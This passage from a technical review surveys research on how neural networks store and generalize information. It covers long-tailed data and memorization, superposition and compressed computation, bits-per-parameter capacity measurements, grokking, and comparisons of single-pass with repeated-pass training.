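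In another of their tasks, the examples in each group share a few fixed bits, the rest are random, and the learner has to name the group. One example doesn't reveal which bits are fixed, so a good learner has to store the irrelevant ones as well. Once it has enough examples to work out which bits matter, a far smaller model will do. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculate that in one natural setting, the irrelevant detail a model must store about a group is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ten examples reduce it to about a tenth.

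More data can therefore reduce the need to memorize even when the model stays the same size. In a long-tailed corpus, though, more data also adds new rare groups, each of which starts with a single example.

### What this means for text that a model sees once

Aitchison's and Feldman's results are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. The goal of one-pass training is a low loss on new text. Feldman's theory implies that for long-tailed data, the learner that does best on new examples has memorized many old ones, because a fact that has appeared once may appear again.

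In Feldman's example, after 50,000 examples the next one has a 17% chance of coming from a group the learner has never seen, where memorizing can't help. It has about an 8% chance of coming from a group seen exactly once, where memorizing helps, and about a 75% chance of coming from a group seen at least twice.

Both figures are 17% because the share of singletons is a standard estimate of the chance of something new. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their analysis doesn't depend on the design of the network, so extra parameters would not remove this error. The small models of Pan and colleagues had a different problem,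 because they lacked the capacity to store even some facts that appeared many times in their training data.

Even where memorizing a singleton would help, a model may not be able to do it in one pass. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* lists estimates in which storage falls from 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures per fact to 1 bit at 100. A fact that appears only once probably leaves a much weaker trace, so real language models may fall well short of Feldman's ideal learner.

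A shortage of storage makes this worse. Feldman points out that methods that limit memorization, including model compression, reduce accuracy most on rare groups. If rare cases are arbitrary, no rule predicts them, so a model too small to store them gets them wrong.

It is unclear how arbitrary the rare cases in text are, and this is the weak point in applying these theorems to language. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, which they acknowledge greatly simplifies real text. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorizing rare items may help a model generalize to new combinations of them. Rare cases in text also often follow common patterns. A model that has never seen the name Sigríður Jónsdóttir can still predict the pronoun "she", because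 Icelandic surnames ending in "-dóttir" belong to women. No such pattern predicts her birthday, so the model can reliably produce it only if it has stored it separately.

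## Theory and toy models: packing features densely versus sharing subroutines

A model has to store a birthday to recall it, but it can answer a sum either by recalling a stored result or by computing it. Sums are therefore a good test case for comparing dense packing with a shared subroutine, a single computation that replaces many stored results.

### A table of sums and a rule for adding

Suppose a network has to answer every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 sums and 199 possible answers, so each answer takes log₂ 199, or about 7.6 bits, and a table of all the answers takes about 76,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the table would fill about 21,000 parameters. Adding a digit to both numbers makes the table more than a hundred times larger.

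| Digits in each number | Entries | Bits per answer | Parameters for the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 7.6 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 11.0 | 3 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 14.3 | 400 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 20.9 | 5.8 trillion |

The method taught in school works one column at a time, so it only needs the result for every combination of two digits and a carry. That makes 200 cases with 20 possible results, or about 860 bits, which would fit into 240 parameters. A network also needs machinery to line up the digits and pass the carries along, which probably costs far more than the 200 cases themselves. Suppose the complete adder takes 100,000 parameters. Then the table is cheaper for two-digit sums, and the adder is about 30 times cheaper for three-digit sums. (An ordinary network runs each layer once, so it may need a separate copy of the column step for each digit, while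 a looped network could run the same layers again. Even with copies, the cost would grow far more slowly than the table.)

A small range of inputs doesn't force a network to learn an algorithm. A model with a billion parameters could store a table of all two-digit sums in 0.002% of its parameters. It would then get every two-digit sum in new text right, so its answers to those sums would be identical to those of a model that had learned to add.

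The table of six-digit sums would not fit even in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, so any model that answers such sums reliably must use some kind of rule. Limited data is another reason. If a corpus contained 100 million different six-digit sums, chosen at random, a model that stored them all could still answer only one in 10,000 randomly chosen sums. A model could also fail to learn six-digit addition, or learn only part of the method. For example, a table of 100 digit pairs is enough to get the last digit of any sum right.

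### How features share neurons

The state of a layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and networks seem to represent many features as directions in the space of these numbers. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are not all at right angles.

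To find out when training leads to superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a grid of weights, with one column for each feature, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

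In the simplest case, two features share one neuron, with weights of 1 and −1. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the neuron's value is 0.8. The network computes 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, which ReLU turns into zero, so both results are correct. If the second feature is also present, with a value of 0.5, the neuron's value is 0.3, and the network wrongly recovers 0.3 and 0, an error called interference. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, the two appear together in only 0.01%, so the network gains far more from representing the second feature than it loses to interference. Without ReLU, every appearance of one feature would produce a false reading for the other, and Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never benefits from superposition.

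When features were common, the trained networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks fitted in more of them, first as opposite pairs and then in other regular shapes, such as five features at the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions. The networks switched abruptly between these arrangements. A network left a feature out, gave it an overlapping direction or gave it a dimension of its own, depending on how rare and important the feature was. The same shortage of neurons can therefore lead a network to drop the less important features or to pack features densely.

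Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating" much larger networks in which each feature would have its own neuron. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, as this would predict. But this is weak evidence of crowding, because such neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, and when features at right angles to one another don't line up with individual neurons (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

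### From storing examples to storing features

A network can also devote a direction to a single training example. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) argue in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that memorized texts are well suited to superposition because the model never has to continue two of them at once, so they don't interfere.

Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of toy network on datasets of different sizes. Their inputs had 10,000 features, each present in about one example in a thousand, and the network had to represent them in two dimensions. On small datasets, the directions of the features formed no clear pattern, but the training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. On large datasets, the network placed five features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other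 9,995. Between these sizes, more training data made the network worse on new examples before making it better, an effect known as double descent. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the overall results, although Jermyn's networks switched from storing examples to storing features at different dataset sizes than the original networks did.

A network of fixed size stops memorizing and starts to generalize as its dataset grows. This switch seems to depend more on whether the data contain enough evidence to identify the features than on whether the network has room for the examples. Jermyn tested the capacity explanation by using stronger weight decay to shrink the weights. If lack of room caused the switch, it should then have happened at a smaller dataset size, but the stronger weight decay did not change when it happened. The networks began to learn general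 features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, whether the features were common or rare, though the match was less exact in networks with more dimensions.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan returned to the datasets of about 1,000 to 10,000 examples, where the earlier networks had been hard to interpret. They found that training had often failed to find the best solution. By trying many learning rates, they obtained memorizing networks with the lowest training loss on datasets of up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond about 1,000 examples, these networks no longer had room to memorize each example exactly, so they stored clusters of similar examples. Ordinary training had already found general features at about 10,000 examples, even though a memorizing network of the same size could have reached a lower training loss.

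These networks trained on every example 50,000 times, so the results apply only loosely to single-epoch pretraining. Jermyn's last experiment, which repeated one example in a dataset of 30,000, is closer to a corpus with some duplicates. Two or three copies changed nothing. With five copies, the network memorized the example by giving it its own direction. It still generalized, representing four general features, but it suppressed a fifth because the memorized example took up the room.

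### Superposition saves neurons but not parameters

In the toy networks, each extra feature adds a column of weights to *W*, even if the number of neurons stays the same. *Computation in Superposition* gives an example in which a network has to accept the names of famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth, and reject mismatches such as Peyton Ruth. One hand-built network assigns each athlete to three of its six neurons and accepts a name only if all three respond fully. This method needs 6 neurons for 8 athletes but only 12 for 64.

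Another version needs two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no two share a first or last name. It gives each first name a different score and the matching last name the negative of that score, so two scores sum to zero only when the names match. But the weights still have to store a score for every name, and more names require more precise scores. A trained network with six neurons used a mixture of the two methods.

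*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that even when superposition reduces the number of neurons a network needs, the weights must still hold a minimum number of bits. In one task, the input has *m* features, only two of which are active at a time, and the network has to output the features in a different order. There are *m*! orders, and each needs different weights, so a counting argument shows that almost every order needs at least log₂ *m*! bits of weights, which is on the order of *m* log *m*. The same kind of bound holds for lists of *m* ANDs, each of which checks whether two particular features are both present. It also holds if the network may get a fixed share of the inputs wrong, provided that share is below one half.

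For a million features, log₂ *m*! is about 18.5 million bits, or 5.1 million parameters at 3.6 bits each. A weight matrix connecting two layers of 2,300 neurons each has enough parameters. In general, these tasks need on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons and *m* log *m* parameters. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to both limits, with about √*m* log *m* neurons and *m* log² *m* parameters. Representing *m* features without computing anything from them can take as few as log *m* neurons, so a layer can represent far more features than it can compute.

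The bound applies to almost all orders but not every one, so a shared subroutine can avoid it. Moving every feature one place along, for example, takes only a few bits to specify. One short rule also generates all trillion entries in the table of six-digit sums, and a network can use that rule by sending many different inputs through the same weights. No such rule generates an arbitrary list of birthdays, so each birthday takes up some of the network's parameter capacity, even though superposition can help the network store the list with fewer neurons.

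### How a network could compute in superposition

Recognizing an athlete's name means computing an AND, because the first and last names both have to match. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show how one layer could compute the AND of every pair of features. Using one neuron per pair would take 4,950 neurons for 100 features. In their construction, each neuron instead connects to a small random set of features and responds when at least two of them are active. To check whether features A and B are both active, the next layer averages all the neurons that connect to both. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active at once.

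The number of neurons then grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. This is compatible with Adler and Shavit's bound on parameters, because computing every AND is one fixed task. If a model needs only certain ANDs, the weights that read them out must record which ones.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a suitable readout can recover all the ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. A researcher may therefore be able to extract a feature that a trained network computes but doesn't use, so Shi and colleagues argue that showing what a feature does requires evidence about the network's later computation.

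Bushnaq and Mendel (*Circuits in Superposition*, 2024) extend the idea from ANDs to entire small networks. They spread copies of each small network's neurons across a large one and assume that only a few small networks are active on any input. The number of small networks that fit depends on how many parameters the large network has, since each separate operation takes additional bits to specify.

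Their original calculation underestimated how errors build up from layer to layer. The corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), gives a limit of roughly

number of small networks ≈ (*D*/*d*)² / *z*²

where *D* is the number of neurons in each layer of the large network, *d* is the same for each small one, and *z* is how many small networks are active at once. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues control the buildup of errors with extra correction layers, while this construction relies on ReLU to silence neurons that only inactive circuits use.

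The practical gain may be modest. *Rotations in Superposition* reports that the construction worked in a hand-coded test when *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below 0.004, where *T* is the number of small networks, *d* is the width of each, and *D* is the width of the large network. At that limit, the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as a small one to hold more of them than it could by giving each its own neurons.

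These constructions keep unrelated tasks separate. *Circuits in Superposition 2* mentions that similar circuits could share some machinery, but warns that their errors may then add up systematically instead of averaging out.

### What training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) tested whether ordinary training would produce such circuits. Newgas trained networks with one hidden layer, usually of 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, of which three were usually active. In the trained networks, every neuron contributed to every output, unlike in the theoretical construction, which uses sparse connections.

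Each neuron's weights took roughly two values, for example 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Suppose every neuron also has an offset of 0.05, and only the two inputs of interest can be active. When both are on, neurons with positive weights for both output 0.25, and the others output 0. When only one is on, neurons with a positive weight for that input output 0.15, whatever the sign of their other weight. The next layer adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and multiplies the result by four. This gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

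Newgas calculates that when few inputs are active, this dense circuit has less noise than the sparse one, because each answer is an average over more neurons. Weight decay also favours spreading each computation across many neurons. The networks used the dense circuit even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own, so overlap doesn't necessarily mean a network is short of neurons. The experiment limited the number of neurons but had plenty of parameters in the layer that read out the answers, so it does not test what happens when parameters are scarce.

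In another toy task, a network with 50 neurons must apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. A network trained on an early version of the task seemed to handle all 100, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is probably not Computation in Superposition*, found that its advantage came from a quirk of the setup, which mixed other features into the targets. With clean targets, the trained network did no better than one that handles half the features and ignores the rest.

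Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then changed the loss while keeping the number of neurons and the inputs the same. With the usual squared error, their network learned half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well, though its output for each was slightly too small. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The experiment shows that a shortage of neurons doesn't by itself determine whether a network packs features densely or ignores some of them. Language models use neither of these losses, so we can't predict from this experiment which they will do.

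### Telling a packed table from a shared subroutine

Suppose a language model answers all two-digit sums correctly, and a researcher wants to know whether it has stored a table of answers or learned to add.

The model's errors when its capacity is strained could help show whether it stores sums in a densely packed table or computes them with an adder. In a table, interference comes from whatever else shares the same neurons, so mistakes should follow no arithmetic pattern and should become more common as the model stores more unrelated items. If the model has an adder, mistakes should depend on the steps of the procedure, for example by clustering in sums with a carry.

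Editing the model gives a sharper test. If the model stores sums in a table, changing its answer to 37 + 48 should leave 38 + 48 alone, and any side effects should fall on items that happen to share the same weights, whether or not they involve numbers. If it adds column by column, disabling the carry from the last digits should break the 4,500 sums in which those digits add up to ten or more and leave the other 5,500 correct. An adder has no separate entry for 37 + 48, so changing only that answer would require storing an exception.

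To check for transfer, the researcher could train the model on 9,000 of the sums and test it on the other 1,000. An adder would get these right, while a pure lookup table would not. If the model uses the same circuit for other tasks that involve addition, such as working out a total price, those tasks should also improve when the adder does.

Heuristics would give results in between. A model that has learned only the rule for last digits would get the last digit of every missing sum right but many of the full answers wrong.

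Overlapping neurons aren't enough to tell dense packing from a shared subroutine, because a circuit for addition can share its neurons with thousands of other circuits, as the small networks do in Bushnaq and Mendel's construction. If switching off whole neurons impairs both addition and French grammar, the two abilities may use the same neurons without sharing a computation. To show that they share one, a researcher would have to alter only that computation, leave the neurons' other functions intact, and find that both abilities change in the way expected from the edit.

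## Experiments that fill a network past its storage limit

To measure how much a network can store, researchers train it on data with no pattern to learn, such as strings of random tokens. Knowing one random string doesn't help predict another, so the network can predict its training strings only by storing them.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, followed the method of Morris and colleagues, using sequences of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A network that has stored nothing needs 11 bits to encode each token and 704 bits to encode a whole sequence. If a trained network can encode one of its training sequences in 100 bits, it has stored 604 bits about that sequence. The researchers added up the stored bits over the training set, then repeated this with larger sets until the total stopped rising. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a million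 parameters is full after about 5,100 sequences.

Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the size of each number raised capacity by only about 9%, so most of the extra bits stored no information about the data.

The limit also depends on how long training lasts. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. They also found that LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. With the same number of parameters, adapters on the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters on its attention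 layers, which move information between positions. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to capacity.

### Storing facts instead of strings

Random strings are unlike what a language model normally has to remember. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies instead. Each person has a name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random, so one person's facts don't help predict another's. Excluding the name, each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the bits in the names and facts, not what the model learned about the sentences around them.

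After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for both deep and shallow networks with a million to half a billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models came fairly close to 2 bits per parameter when all their parameters were counted. After only 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a network needs about 258 million parameters to store the facts about ten million people, which total roughly 516 million bits including the names.

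A model can be exposed to a fact 1,000 times without training for 1,000 epochs. In the main experiment, a program wrote a new biography for each exposure, choosing among 50 sentence patterns for each fact and shuffling the order of the facts. The network therefore trained on each fact 1,000 times but almost never on the same text twice. Popular facts are repeated in a similar way in real corpora. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a single pass over a large web crawl would show a model the capital of the United States a million times.

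Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times. These networks stored slightly less, because they used some capacity to store the arrangement of the sentences. The stored facts were also much less useful. In their earlier experiments, networks trained this way could recite the biographies but could answer almost no questions about them, even after training on questions about other people. So varied wording can make a stored fact easier to use, even when the fact is arbitrary.

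### What text that never returns does to storage

Most web text contains facts that a model will rarely use again, such as product serial numbers. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies of two groups of people. One-eighth of the training tokens described people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths, the junk, described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared during training.

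With this 1:7 ratio, the network stored as little as a twentieth of what it had stored about the useful group without the junk, although it still saw each useful fact 100 times. That would be about 0.05 bits per parameter instead of 1.

The junk seems mainly to have slowed learning rather than filled the network's storage, with updates from junk facts that would never recur interfering with updates from the useful ones. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the network learned almost nothing about the people in the junk, who appeared too rarely. More training also recovered much of the loss. With junk in the data, the network stored a third as much after 300 exposures to each useful fact as it had after 100 exposures without junk, and about three-quarters as much after 1,000.

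Two results fit this explanation. When the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm, even though it made up seven-eighths of the tokens. And when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of each useful biography, which let the network distinguish it from the junk, the 20-fold loss shrank to a factor of two. They suggest that web addresses such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose in real training data.

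This matters for single-epoch pretraining because text that appears only once can reduce what a network stores without teaching it anything more general. In this experiment, the network forgot or never learned facts that it had room to store.

### Why the measurements differ

Other experiments give figures between about 0.5 and 2.2 bits, for several reasons.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reports storage of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for random facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For each set of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest network that could learn all of them. The figure counts every parameter, including those in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and grew with the number of facts. The largest set had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The network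 that learned it had about 316,000 parameters in its embedding table and only 4,617 elsewhere. Counting only those 4,617 would give about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the embedding table.

The 0.8 bits in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* come from very small networks, with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Their training used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both tend to make arbitrary details harder to store. The scoring was also stricter, because a confident wrong answer lowered the total, while Tan and colleagues never scored a sequence below zero.

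Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. Over a full training run of their deeper networks, the most common sequence appeared about four million times and the rarest about 42 times. The number of exposures also varies enormously in real pretraining, so this setup is closer to it than an experiment that repeats every string equally often. The networks stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter.

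| Data | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | About a million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Random tokens, in a model already trained on Wikipedia | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Random facts | Up to 40,000 exposures each | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Biographies | 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| Biographies | 100 exposures each | 1 |
| Biographies mixed with junk | 100 exposures each | About 0.05 |
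| Random binary sequences | Very unequal exposures | 0.5 to 1 |
| Random labels, with weight decay and dropout | Up to 5,000 epochs | 0.8 |

The highest figures are the best estimates of how much a network can store, while the lower ones mostly reflect how much it stored under a particular kind of training. For a fact that appears a few dozen times in a corpus, the limit set by training probably matters more than the network's maximum capacity.

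Networks can also get better at memorizing. After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the random sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, could store some of the new sequences after a single exposure. Since the sequences were random, the network could not have learned anything about the new ones in advance, so it must have learned something about how to store them.

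Nguyen and colleagues attributed part of this improvement to the layers' different roles. The attention layer learned to pass on a summary that identified the sequence, and the feed-forward layers used this summary to look up the next bit. To test this, the researchers took a network that had learned the second set and forgotten the first, and restored its old feed-forward weights while keeping its new attention weights. The hybrid recalled the first set better than chance.

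The attention layer had therefore learned a kind of subroutine that worked for any sequence but only helped store arbitrary strings. A network under pressure to store many separate items can learn a general mechanism and still only memorize.

### When real text outgrows the network

In ordinary text, a low loss on a training example doesn't show that the network has memorized it. A network may predict the end of "the cat sat on the" because it has seen that document or because it knows the phrase from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues separated the two with a reference model, a large language model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

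memorized bits = max(0, bits under the reference model − bits under the trained model)

Suppose the reference model needs 210 bits to encode a passage, and a small network that trained on the passage needs 150. The difference, 60 bits, counts as memorized. If the small network needs 230 bits, nothing counts as memorized, even if the network has memorized a few words, because the reference model can encode the passage in fewer bits from general knowledge.

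The choice of reference model affects how much memorization is measured. A weak reference would make some of the small network's general knowledge look like memorization, while one that had memorized the passage would hide some of the small network's memorization. Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on the full data distribution as their reference.

The 2026 conference version of *How much can language models memorize?* covers hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. For the experiments on text, the researchers cut web pages into passages of 64 tokens and removed duplicates. They then trained networks of each size on more and more passages.

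While the training set was small, the networks memorized nearly all of it. Once the set held more information than a network could store, the network memorized less about particular passages and began to predict new text better. Around that point, the loss on new text showed double descent, as it had in the toy networks of Henighan and colleagues.

A network that stores 3.6 bits per parameter, trained on text that takes 2.8 bits per token, should be full at roughly 1.3 tokens per parameter. For a network with a million parameters, this is about 20,000 passages of 64 tokens. A small network predicts text less well than the 2.8-bit figure assumes, so it would fill up somewhat sooner.

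Modern language models train on far more than 1.3 tokens per parameter. Even the classic compute-optimal ratio is 20, so these models finish training well beyond the crossover. But Morris and colleagues trained each network on a fixed set for many epochs, which gave it time to memorize everything it could. A model that reads new text at every step doesn't have that time, so we shouldn't expect its loss on new text to rise and fall as it passes 1.3 tokens per parameter.

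### Whether generalization waits for full storage

Morris and colleagues originally wrote that "grokking" begins when a network's capacity fills. In the abstract of the conference version, they wrote instead that models "begin to generalize" at this point. The change is sensible, because grokking happens in a single network as it keeps training on the same data, while they compared networks that had finished training on datasets of different sizes.

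That comparison mixes two effects, because a larger training set strains the network's storage and also contains more evidence of general patterns. One way to separate them is to keep the data fixed and change the size of the network.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* does this for division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 at a prime *p*. If *p* is 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. The networks trained on half of all problems and had to solve the other half.

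The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the new ones. Somewhat larger networks solved the new problems as soon as they had learned the training problems. Even larger networks memorized the training problems first and generalized later, which is called grokking.

Some of these results support the capacity argument. For several primes, the smallest networks that succeeded had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to store all the training answers, so they must have learned something more compact than a table. But many networks large enough to store the table also generalized immediately. With *p* = 107, storing the training answers would take about 49,000 parameters at the 0.8 bits per parameter measured for these networks, yet at least one of ten networks with about 137,000 parameters generalized without delay.

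The proposed explanation is that grokking depends on whether a network memorizes faster than it generalizes. The researchers measured how many epochs each network took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information, and how long it took to learn to solve new division problems. When memorizing took longer, the network usually generalized at once, and when memorizing was faster, it usually grokked. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too high.

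Capacity affects this race well before storage is full. If *f* is the fraction of a network's capacity that the random answers would fill, the time needed to memorize them was roughly

epochs to memorize ≈ 12 × *e*^(11.1*f*)

Memorizing answers that would fill a tenth of the network took about 37 epochs, and memorizing answers that would fill half of it took about 3,100. Generalizing also took longer in smaller networks, but the difference was not as steep. A network with plenty of room to memorize can therefore still learn the rule first, because memorizing is slow.

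More data should also favour the rule, since there is more to memorize and more evidence to learn from. The researchers extrapolated their formulas and predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of network would reliably memorize first. This was roughly right, with exceptions at 173, 181 and 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199. But the formulas need new constants for each training setup, and nobody has measured the time to memorize and the time to learn the rule for ordinary text.

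A full network may also not use a regularity that would save space. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* includes sets of facts in which half follow from the other half. For example, if Ana is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ana's. A network that used this rule would have much less to store. But when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the smallest networks that could learn these facts were no smaller than those for random facts. The saving appeared only after they also tuned the weight decay and the way the learning rate fell during training. The pressure on storage was intense in both cases, because all these networks were as small as the search could make them, so whether they used the rule depended on the details of training.

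### Following one network through training

If a network could generalize only after its storage was full, its early progress should come from memorizing. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, looked for this pattern in an artificial language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a word from the sixth category either before or after them.

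The five ordered words can form 100,000 combinations. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on sentences containing 50,000 of these and tested them on others. A network that had learned nothing would need 35.4 bits to encode a sentence. One that had learned the grammar perfectly, but not which combinations were in the training set, would need 20.9. If a network needed fewer than 20.9 bits for its training sentences, it must have memorized something about them.

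In networks of three sizes, the code lengths for training sentences and new ones first fell together toward 20.9 bits. After 5,000 steps, before the networks had finished their first pass over the training sentences, the two code lengths were still nearly equal. The smallest network then stayed close to 20.9 bits for both. The largest memorized the training combinations and became much worse at predicting new ones, and the middle one did the same to a lesser extent.

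Listing which 50,000 of the 100,000 combinations were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. Judging roughly from the networks' dimensions, at 3.6 bits per parameter the smallest could hold only about 6,000 bits, the middle one about 100,000 and the largest over 700,000. Capacity seems to have determined how much each network could eventually memorize. But the largest network still learned the grammar first, even though it had several times the capacity needed for the list.

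This is compatible with the measurements of Morris and colleagues. A network trained for long enough on a small set may learn general patterns early and still end up memorizing the set. With a set too large to memorize, it would keep relying on the patterns. Comparing only the finished networks would then show less memorization and more generalization as the data grew, even though each network had begun to generalize near the start of training.

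The artificial language makes generalization easy because it has one simple grammar and every word appears in thousands of combinations. In real text, some patterns are common and others appear only a few times, so a model may generalize early about word order while it is still memorizing dates.

### How many different tasks the data contain

The amount of data can vary separately from the number of different things to learn from it. For example, a network can train on billions of new examples that all come from the same few tasks.

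*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) builds on experiments by Raventós and colleagues (2023). In those experiments, each task was a linear formula that turns a list of numbers into one output, plus some noise. A transformer saw several examples from one formula and had to predict the next output. When training used only a few formulas, the network behaved as if no others existed and did badly on new ones. It switched to a general method for fitting a linear formula to the examples it was given when training included enough different formulas.

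Wurgaft and colleagues found the same switch in this task and two others. In the simplest task, each training sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns, with each ball put back before the next draw. The network has to predict the next colour.

Suppose a network is trained on draws from only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and a sequence begins with three reds and a blue. If the network has memorized the urns, it can infer that the sequence probably comes from the first, and it gives the next ball an 84% chance of being red. If it instead treats every mixture as equally likely and relies on the balls drawn so far, it gives red a 67% chance. Memorizing gives better predictions for the two training urns, but the second method works for any urn.

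With more urns in the training data, the memorizing method has more to store, while the general method stays the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that a network trades off how well each method predicts against how complex it is. This tradeoff resembles the two-part code of minimum description length. Using a formula with three adjustable constants, they predicted their transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using the weights.

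Longer training favors memorizing the urns, because the advantage is small for each sequence but adds up over many sequences and can eventually outweigh the extra complexity. With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first used the general method and later switched to the memorizing one.

This reversal is strong evidence against the idea that a network generalizes only when it runs out of capacity. The same network later memorized the tasks without gaining any parameters, so it had enough capacity to do so from the start. It used the general method first because that method was simpler.

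Every training sequence was new, as in single-epoch pretraining, but the networks could still memorize the tasks because the tasks recurred. Similarly, a language model that never trains on the same page twice can learn the patterns of a particular website or the standard questions in a textbook, and do less well on unfamiliar websites or questions.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the training time before a network switched to memorizing grew more than in proportion to the number of tasks, so doubling the tasks more than doubled the time. If a corpus gained new kinds of problems as fast as it gained text, a model trained on it might therefore never switch to memorizing them. But if the extra text mostly repeated familiar kinds of problems, longer training could make the model less general, even in a single pass.

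## Experiments comparing one pass with repeated passes

To test whether new data at every step matters, researchers can train two identical networks for the same number of steps, one on fresh examples throughout and the other on many passes over a small fixed set.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared one pass with repeated passes on images. CIFAR10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used an image generator to make six million similar ones and an accurate classifier to label them. They trained one network for 100 epochs on 50,000 of these generated images and an identical network for one epoch on five million.

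The two networks did about equally well on new pictures until the one trained with repeated passes had almost finished learning its training set. After that, it had little left to learn from, while the one-pass network could keep improving. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the test with 500 randomly chosen network designs, from 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and the final errors of the two networks in each pair were often within 3% of each other.

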